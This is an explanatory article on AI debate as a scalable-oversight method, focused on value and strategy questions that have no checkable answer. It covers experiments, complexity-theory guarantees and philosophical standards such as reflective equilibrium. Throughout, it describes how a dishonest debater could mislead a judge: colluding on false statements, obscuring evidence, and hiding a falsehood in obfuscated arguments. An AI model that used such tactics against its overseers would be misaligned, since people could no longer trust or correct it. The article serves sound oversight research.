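# AI debate on questions of value, strategy and judgment that have no checkable answer

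## How AI debate works and which questions lack a checkable answer

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict on who won serves as the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising systems that know more or can do more than their human supervisors.

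In a debate about a mathematical proof or the plot of a novel, the question has a right answer whether or not the judge finds it. Many of the questions people most want help with have no answer key, such as whether a policy is fair, whether a company should enter a market, or which research programme deserves the next ten years of funding. It is not obvious what a verdict on these questions would be evidence of.

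### The game and its central claim

In an AI debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names as winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The payoffs are zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

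Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but decided this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward beforehand, so the two systems could collude on false statements that sound consistent. Under a zero-sum reward, each debater can gain by exposing flaws in the other's case.

The debaters train by self-play, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which copies of one model take both sides and improve against each other. This keeps the sides roughly equal in strength, which matters because a much stronger debater might win with lies its opponent could not refute. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so another model learns to predict them and judges most of the training debates. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the debater's opening answer, because a well-trained debater opens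 with the answer it is likely to be able to defend.

The rules do not assign sides, unlike those of a courtroom or a school debating club. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, because that makes the result easier to score.

Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They illustrate the claim with a photograph that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a small rectangle in it marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the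 rectangle too. The disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Bob is at a disadvantage because his lie has to fit every surrounding fact and Alice can choose which part of it to challenge.

In the 2018 paper's one formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit in advance to one false digit, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from requiring the liar to commit.

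Irving and colleagues call the claim an empirical one, to be tested in each setting. Their complexity-theory result assumes a judge who makes no errors, so it cannot settle whether the claim holds for human judges. Cases where the claim fails are easy to find. If both debaters saw how a coin landed but the judge never can, their debate is no use to the judge, because neither can show any evidence. Refuting a lie can also take more ability than telling it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving imagines a world with exactly one black swan, where a debater who denies that black swans exist will win unless the opponent can find that bird.

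### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with a standard baseline called consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, that method trains the model to give plausible answers, whether or not they are true. Consultancy makes this risk explicit by assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

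The questions came from a hard reading-comprehension test on science fiction stories. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short verbatim quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In human consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, a problem that should grow as consultants become more skilled. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, possibly because the model was not yet very good at arguing or deceiving.

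How much a win over consultancy proves is open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but they called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. They therefore tested open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. Judges found it equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner comparison. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases together, with no rebuttals. Any further gain from debate then measures what refutation adds.

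Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

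The exchange leaves out nearly everything one could say about the two places, by design. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers toward the branch where the opponent is weakest, so Bali's survival on this path is evidence that it would have survived the others. For the same reason, a debater may not go back and change her answer. If Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii on her second turn, she should lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

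The traveller's preferences enter this debate at the second move, although it appears to be about passports. Bali's warmth counts in its favour only if she wants to be warm, and the passport matters only if she will not postpone the trip. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a longer version in which one possible reply is that the vacation can wait. In another branch, one debater objects that Bali is far too hot and the other answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge can check this claim about herself by consulting her own preferences.

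This debate can settle on an answer because the judge is the traveller and only her preferences count. The argument that Alice can win only by opening with the best destination also assumes that the judge can rank the destinations consistently. If she prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, no best destination exists, and whoever answers second can always win.

It is unclear whether to count the preferences she has now or those she will have on the beach. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a similar question, which restaurant to visit, and suggest measuring an answer's distance from the truth by how dissatisfied the diner would be there. By that measure, the right answer depends on her experience at the restaurant, so she may be wrong even if she was sure of her choice beforehand.

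The judge's instructions call for statements that are useful as well as true, so judging also involves values. In the 2019 interview, Irving said that a good debate about the question "What should we do?" would have to go into ethics, metaethics and strategy.

### Four reasons an answer cannot be checked

Debate fits best when an answer exists but the judge cannot see it. With the science fiction stories, for example, anyone with time to read the text could check the judge's verdict, and a verbatim quotation gives the judge solid evidence.

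The answers to questions of strategy come late, only in part, or never. One example is the decision whether to release a new AI system based on a safety assessment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that researchers cannot put an advanced system into situations where it could do serious harm just to see what it does. If the assessment is too optimistic, the error may be discovered only after release, possibly through a catastrophe. If the developer holds the system back, nobody learns how the release would have gone. Debaters can still argue from evidence about the past, but the judge has to rule before anyone can check their arguments against the outcome.

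Experts decide some questions by taste, such as which research directions are worth pursuing. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where clear criteria are missing and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people recognise a picture of a bus at once even though they find it hard to state what makes it one. It becomes a problem when human judgement is also systematically flawed, as it has often been in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have approved research that built on it. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

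The remaining reason a question may lack a checkable answer is that the answer depends on what matters and how much. Kovařík and Carey give the example of asking which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. They contrast it with algebra and Go, where it is easy to tell who won, and warn that on the policy question a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. Even honest debaters could agree on every forecast of wages, tax receipts and reunited families and still disagree about the policies, because one gives the interests of would-be migrants the same weight as those of citizens and the other does not. In Kovařík and Carey's model, every question has a measure of how far an answer lies from the truth, and for this question someone first has to define that measure. One option is to measure the distance from the verdict a person would reach after ideal reflection, an idea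 philosophers discuss as reflective equilibrium.

Real questions usually combine several of these. The immigration policy also has effects that show up decades later, and it depends on statistics the judge has never seen. A single debate may therefore contain some steps she can verify, some where she must trust someone's judgement, and one where she has to decide what she cares about.

### What the 2018 proposal left open

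Irving and colleagues wrote that one could accept that debate works for photographs of cats, the easy case, and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions: "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They assume here that some moral sentiments are wrong but do not say by what standard. They suggested picking a domain where people's unaided answers are prone to bias and checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. Their list of future work includes experiments on moral questions with biased judges.

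Judges may also show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Proposed remedies include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and learning which questions people judge badly. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, says people may be poor judges because they "will believe whatever they want to believe". Irving and Askell later described debate as an amplifier that gives better answers to judges who correct their biases when someone points them out, and worse answers to judges who enjoy having them confirmed. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes but did not know which side people fall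 on.

A debate also follows only one line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several together. This limitation matters more for value questions than the paper suggests. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is otherwise unclear whether it works. Moral considerations often do not combine so simply. For example, a broken promise may count heavily in one situation and hardly at all in another.

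### The measurement problem

Irving and Askell state a difficulty that affects every experiment in the field. Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, because developers could train directly on such a source if it existed. But without one, nobody can tell whether the debate reached the right answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still motivates debate by tasks with "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions", such as a social science research project carried out by an AI agent. The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, use only domains where the answer is verifiable.

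Experimenters usually get around this difficulty by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Irving and Askell's requirements for such a task include plausible false answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts the judge can check. Several of these requirements conflict, since a question with a firm answer is often too easy and a realistic one too hard. Judges may also know the answer already, so the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) take account of what each judge believed before the debate. Without that correction, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both judges started at about 85%, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy.

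For value questions, Irving proposed two partial substitutes for a checkable answer. The first uses a case where few people dispute part of the answer. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical résumés drew different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. If a debater can win by playing on the name, debate has failed the test. The test is sound but narrow, because a judge could ignore every name and still rank the candidates badly for other reasons.

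The other substitute takes two experts who agree on an answer and has one of them argue against it. Irving and Askell tried this informally with questions in theoretical computer science. In an early attempt, even the layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding of the question. They then let the judge ask questions during the debate, and every judge in the next one identified the honest side. However, this method uses expert agreement as a stand-in for truth, and experts can agree on something false, as physicists of the 1880s would have about the aether.

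Results from checkable questions apply to uncheckable ones only if the judges' skill transfers. Irving and Askell list this as an open question, and say that without such transfer they would have little confidence in debate where no independent source of truth is available. They also note that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, though the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better. There is a further doubt about questions of value, because judges in these experiments practise spotting which of two debaters is lying. That skill would help them very little in an immigration debate where both sides report the facts correctly.

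## What the mathematical guarantees promise when the judge's values are the standard

Experiments on value questions have no answer key, but a mathematician can define what counts as the right answer, set the rules of the debate and prove which debater can win. Much of the case for debate rests on theorems of this kind. Each one represents the judge as a mathematical object, so its relevance to a value question depends on how closely that object resembles a person with values.

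### From a single judgment to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure H that takes a question q and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without debate, the judge answers q alone, and H covers the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. A system trained on the judge's answers learns to imitate her.

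Suppose an AI system may show her something, x, before she answers. The question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1. This gives the class NP, where finding a solution may be hard but checking one is easy, as with a sudoku. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first debater, Alice, needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. In other words, her opening has to survive anything Bob can say. Each further turn adds a layer:

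there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a formula of this form can express every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so it may run for an extremely long time even if it has little. One problem in PSPACE is deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved it.

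Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for her to compute. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob names a quarter, and after 100 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge does only some addition and subtraction, then checks whether that number is prime.

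Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" such that perfect play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. They describe the result as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge's weakness need not limit what debaters can learn.

### What perfect play returns for a given judge

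In the theorem, the problem comes first and the mathematician then designs a judge to fit it. For the primes, that judge can add, subtract and test one number. Nobody can design a human judge this way. If H is a particular person, the long formula still has a value, but it depends on how that person judges. It is 1 if Alice has a line of argument that leaves the person saying yes whatever Bob replies. Perfect play therefore returns the verdict the person would give at the end of the best argument, which is right only if the person judges correctly at that point.

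If the judge comparing the two immigration policies gives no weight to the interests of would-be migrants, well-trained debaters would not raise those interests, and the debate would settle on whichever policy serves citizens better. A judge who weighs citizens and would-be migrants equally could hear equally strong debaters, with the same facts available, and choose the other policy, even though both debates would be examples of perfect play.

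Kovařík and Carey prove something similar in a toy model where each debater reveals one feature of the world per round. The judge updates her beliefs perfectly but will consider only a limited number of features. The debaters score by how close their answers come to her final belief. The best answers lie between the lowest and the highest belief that skilled opponents can lead her to, depending on who speaks first. The truth plays no part in the scoring, but under perfect play the winning answer matches it if the debate has enough rounds for one debater to reveal every feature that matters. More rounds help with a question of fact by bringing out more facts, but they would not settle how much weight a migrant's interests deserve unless that weight were itself a feature of the world that the judge could inspect.

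Real judges also fall well short of the ideal on questions that have an answer key. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong in more than two cases out of five.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The 2018 theorem also allows both debaters unlimited computing power. An honest debater might therefore need an exponential number of steps to defend the truth, more than any real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest debater keeps its advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

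They also changed the model of the judge, representing human judgment as an oracle, O, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The answers may be random, so each question has some probability of a yes. M is the plan that the debaters should follow, such as a set of instructions in plain English that calls for a human judgment at certain steps. The right answer is, by definition, the one that M gives when O supplies the judgments. One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract, for which "correctness is defined by human judgement".

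Some famous theorems show that one untrusted adviser can convince a weak checker of very hard truths, but they don't hold when the computation relies on a black box. Competition is then necessary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case using two opposed debaters.

In the paper's example of the protocol, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction in her plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When the debate reaches a particular study, Alice states the probability that a person would find such a flaw in it, say 3/4. The debaters then draw a random number to settle that step as yes or no, and each supplies part of the number so that neither can rig the draw. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he can stop the debate at this step. The judge then asks human raters the question many times. Alice wins if the share of yes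 answers is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step stands. People therefore judge at most one step, however long the plan is. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability.

A dishonest Alice could still try to cheat a little at every step. If she shades each probability by an amount too small to detect, the errors might add up over a thousand steps to a different conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require M to be K-Lipschitz. Let O′ be any other oracle, and let P stand for the probability of a yes. Then, for every input,

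|P(M using O) − P(M using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between P(O) and P(O′) on any single question)

If every judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the result shifts by less than K points. The number of human answers needed to settle the disputed step grows with K². For a plan with T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

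### Twenty families

Suppose a judge assesses an immigration policy by looking at 20 families it would affect and deciding whether it treats each family fairly. She could turn these judgments into a verdict on the policy in several ways.

She might pick one family at random and follow her judgment about it. The probability that the policy passes is then the average of the 20 probabilities. If each of them shifts by at most one point, the average also shifts by at most one point, so K is about 1.

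She might instead require the policy to be fair to all 20. If she is certain to say yes in every case, the policy is certain to pass, but if her probability of a yes drops to 99% in each case, the policy passes with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A one-point shift in each judgment therefore moves the result by 18 points. For very small shifts the multiplier approaches 20, so K is about 20.

The proof sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect r = 192 d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question. Alice loses the dispute if her stated probability differs from the share of yes answers by 1/(4d) or more. When K is 1, this margin is 1/600 and the judge needs about 20 million answers. When K is 20, the margin is 1/12,000 and she needs about 8 billion, roughly one from every person alive. Requiring a majority of at least 11 families gives a K of about 3.6, for which she needs about 260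 million answers.

These figures come from a worst-case proof and are a poor guide to what a working system would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using a slightly different protocol with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version. Better constants would shrink all the figures, but the K² factor would remain, so the rule that requires fairness to every family would still need about 400 times as much checking as the random pick.

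### Whether moral judgment fits the model

The model requires each question to have one fixed probability that the judge will answer yes. This may be close enough to true when she judges whether a study has a flaw, but a moral view can change while she is forming it. She may lean towards calling the separation of a family fair, then read about the family's history and lean the other way. One could try to keep the assumption by treating everything she has read as part of the question, and the protocol does pass along the earlier steps on which a judgment depends. That does not help if the debate changes how she sees fairness in general, because her answers to every later question then shift as well.

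Both honest debaters also have to know these probabilities very precisely. When K is 1, the proof has an honest Alice estimate the judge's probability to within a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgments. The problem may be more basic on moral questions, because the judge may not have a view that is precise even to ten points.

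The answers to repeated questions must also be independent of each other. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) explicitly states this assumption for the same model. A person who answers the same moral question a thousand times will remember her first answer and probably repeat it, so the thousand answers carry little more information than one. Asking a thousand different people would make the answers independent, but the probability would then measure the share of a population that says yes, and the standard would be public opinion rather than one judge's values. That share is a sensible target when competent raters are looking for a flaw in a caffeine study, but many people would object to using it to decide whether a policy is fair. A developer could also train a model to predict the judge's answers and query it millions of times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues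 expect such a model to have flaws, and the debate would then follow the model's imperfect copy of her values.

Moral outlooks differ in whether they meet the low-sensitivity condition on the plan. Someone who thinks a policy is unjust if it violates even one person's basic rights is applying something like the all-20 rule. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms is closer to the majority rule, where changing a few judgments often doesn't change the verdict. Under the guarantees, the first outlook takes much more work to supervise, but this has no bearing on whether it is correct.

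The theorem also covers only cases where M outputs yes with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, a limit that matters most on contested questions. If the judge follows one random family and the average probability is 55%, the theorem does not determine who should win. Such uncertainty is common on value questions, and more debate may not remove it.

### Obfuscated arguments and later protocols

The guarantee of doubly-efficient debate requires that the debater be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, even though they will check only one. The 2018 idea was more ambitious. Debaters would break a question into parts, then break up one part, and never write out the rest. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it, so the dishonest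 debater wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice still claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says no interval contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

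The problem first appeared in experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems. Irving describes them in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Barnes fixed several other weaknesses in the rules before getting stuck on this one. A debater would make a long argument that sounded right, the opponent would say it must contain a flaw, and the first debater would demand to know where. Irving says there is still no good solution.

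Moral philosophy has similar arguments, in which a series of plausible steps leads to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts, and philosophers disagree about which step to reject. No quick test like the one for primes can settle whether the conclusion is true, so the judge cannot be sure whether one of the steps is false or whether she should accept the conclusion.

Prover-estimator debate reduces the problem by having Bob assign a probability to each part of the claim instead of finding the false one. Alice still breaks the claim into parts. She then chooses a probability that she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part until a human judges the last one. If Alice has hidden one falsehood among ten parts and neither debater can find it, Bob gives each part a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice cannot show that any of these probabilities is far off, so she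 gains almost nothing from hiding the falsehood.

In return, honest arguments have to be stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If no stable breakdown exists, an honest Alice may lose even though she is right. An honest Bob can still beat a false argument, at least on average over many questions, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an early version's definition of stability.

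*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this with a guarantee that holds for every question rather than on average. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Bob can show that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive, in which case she loses immediately, or he can pick one of her parts at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. In the example of the favourable studies, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part if her conclusion is false. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 studies agree, a single error would overturn the majority, so he would have to check all 50.

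If a policy must be fair to all 20 families, arguing that it is fair has a higher sensitivity than arguing that it is unfair. If Alice argues that the policy is fair, she needs all 20 judgments, so the sensitivity is 20. If she argues that it is unfair because it wrongs only the seventh family, the verdict depends on that one judgment, so the sensitivity is 1. A strict limit on sensitivity would therefore let debaters condemn policies on grounds of rights but make it very hard to defend one on the same grounds.

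The effect of sensitivity also multiplies with each level of the debate. Over three levels, a sensitivity of 4 gives Bob at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false claim in a single run, while a sensitivity of 20 guarantees him only 1 in 8,000. Repeating the debate makes up for this, but higher sensitivity requires many more runs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box. To get past this limit, a designer would need to know how the judge produces answers in something like the detail that source code gives, which seems implausible for human judgment.

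Both of these protocols replace the random oracle with one that always gives the same answer to the same question. This removes the need for millions of samples, but it is a stronger assumption about the judge. It fails for a person who is torn about a moral question, because they have no fixed answer.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads about 20 bits, most of them to learn where Bob is pointing. These 20 bits measure something different from the 20 million answers, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. The judge reads very little to find the disputed step, but settling it can take far more work when it depends on an uncertain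 human judgment. The model also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments do not arise in it. The paper lists how much work it takes to consult "human value oracles" among its open problems.

### Whether the guarantees reach value questions

These theorems can be read as applying to value questions, relative to the judge's values, because the proofs never require the oracle to report facts. Whether a study has a clear flaw is already a matter of judgment, and a question about fairness can replace it without changing the mathematics. The plan M could even describe moral reflection, in which the judge lists the considerations, hears the best objection to each, revises her view and concludes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show for the doubly-efficient protocol that if a person could verify a solution by very extensive reflection, two competing debaters can let her verify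 it with a small, fixed amount of judgment. She would get the conclusion of her own long reflection without having to go through it. The theorems don't settle whose reflection should count or what form it should take.

A sceptic can reply that this guarantee measures the verdict only against the judge. If a policy is unjust whatever she thinks of it, the theorem holds equally well for a judge who approves of it. There is some reason to trust long human checking of the caffeine studies, because later trials tend to expose mistakes about caffeine. Philosophers dispute whether moral mistakes are exposed in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results still hold if the oracle gets some answers wrong. For a value question, even stating that problem requires an account of what makes a person's moral judgment wrong.

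The sceptic also has an objection that does not depend on moral truth. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all parties agree in advance on the rule that combines the answers to the parts. People can often agree that a majority of sound studies settles a scientific claim, but they frequently disagree about which combining rule to use for a moral question. If one side treats a violation of rights as decisive and the other weighs it against other considerations, they could agree on all 20 families and still reach opposite verdicts. Someone has to choose the rule before the debate starts, and that choice may decide the outcome.

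The relative reading correctly describes what the theorems prove, but its usefulness depends on whether the judge meets their conditions. The traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali comes close, because her preferences are fairly settled and she can say how she weighs warmth against cost. The judge of an immigration policy is much further from meeting them, since her answers may change as she listens and she may not have decided how to combine them. For her, the theorems describe what debate would achieve if she already had stable answers and a rule for combining them.

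## Reflection as the standard of a right answer, with and without moral truth

The judge of the immigration debate has not decided how much a migrant's interests should count, so a theorem that measures the verdict against her present answers gives her little guidance. One remedy is to measure the verdict against the answer she would reach if she thought for long enough, with the right information and no mistakes. Philosophers developed such standards long before anyone applied them to AI. Under most of them, a person can be wrong about what is valuable even if no outside authority exists to correct her, because her present opinion can differ from the one she would hold on reflection.

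### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known standard comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls his method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, until her principles and judgments fit together.

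Suppose the immigration judge is sure that a country must not send a refugee back to be killed, but also accepts the principle that a government should always put its own citizens first. The two conflict, so she might add an exception to the principle for people in mortal danger. She then has to ask whether hunger counts as mortal danger, and her answer may lead her to change the principle again.

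In a narrow equilibrium, she only removes inconsistencies from the views she started with. Rawls and Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method, preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she considers every principle her judgments might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from economics to the nature of persons. She may end up abandoning convictions she held firmly at the start. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process and treated it as an ideal to approach.

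It is less clear what she would learn from an equilibrium. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's own partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. If a debate reproduced her equilibrium, it would describe her sense of justice on the psychological reading, but on Daniels's it would give her a justification for her view, which is a stronger claim.

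Irving and Askell adapted the idea to AI in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They take the right answer to a question about values to be the one a person would give if she had learned to avoid her biases, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as she liked. People answer such questions badly because they lack these advantages. Irving and Askell leave open whether any action is good "in some objective and universal sense", because even if some are, nobody yet has a way to train an AI system on that kind of goodness.

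### Ideal observers, informed selves and copies

Other philosophers specify the ideal thinker directly. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person's desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts.

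Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as he actually is. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but holds that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

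*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a standard for a very powerful AI system that would act for all of humanity. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls having box B Fred's volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together, so far as their wishes would then agree.

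The clause about who we wish to be covers cases that information alone would not settle. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger as he matured. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, limits the AI system to doing what most existing people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want in common.

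Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed indirect normativity in 2012. A designer specifies an AI system's goal by describing a hypothetical process in which a person with practically unlimited time and computing power works out what to value. The system has to act on its best estimate of the result. In HCH (a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH"), which he proposed in 2016, a person answering a question can send smaller questions to copies of herself, who can consult further copies. No copy has to think for long, but together they could do more thinking than one person could in a lifetime.

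### How a debate stands in for reflection

HCH is the proposal closest to debate. Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification, Christiano's method for training an AI system to approximate this tree of consultations. In amplification, a person splits a question into parts, the system answers them, and the person combines the answers into a full answer that the system then trains on. In debate, an opponent chooses which part to examine by looking for the weakest part of the answer.

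In the immigration case, one copy of the judge might weigh the loss to a separated family, another might read the evidence on wages, and a third might look for a principle that fits what the others report. The copy at the top would then draw the conclusion. In the debate, Alice claims that this reflection would favour one of the policies. Bob challenges the part he thinks she has misreported, perhaps the evidence on wages, and the real judge rules only on that part. If a strong Bob can find nothing worth challenging, that is evidence that the whole process would end where Alice says it would.

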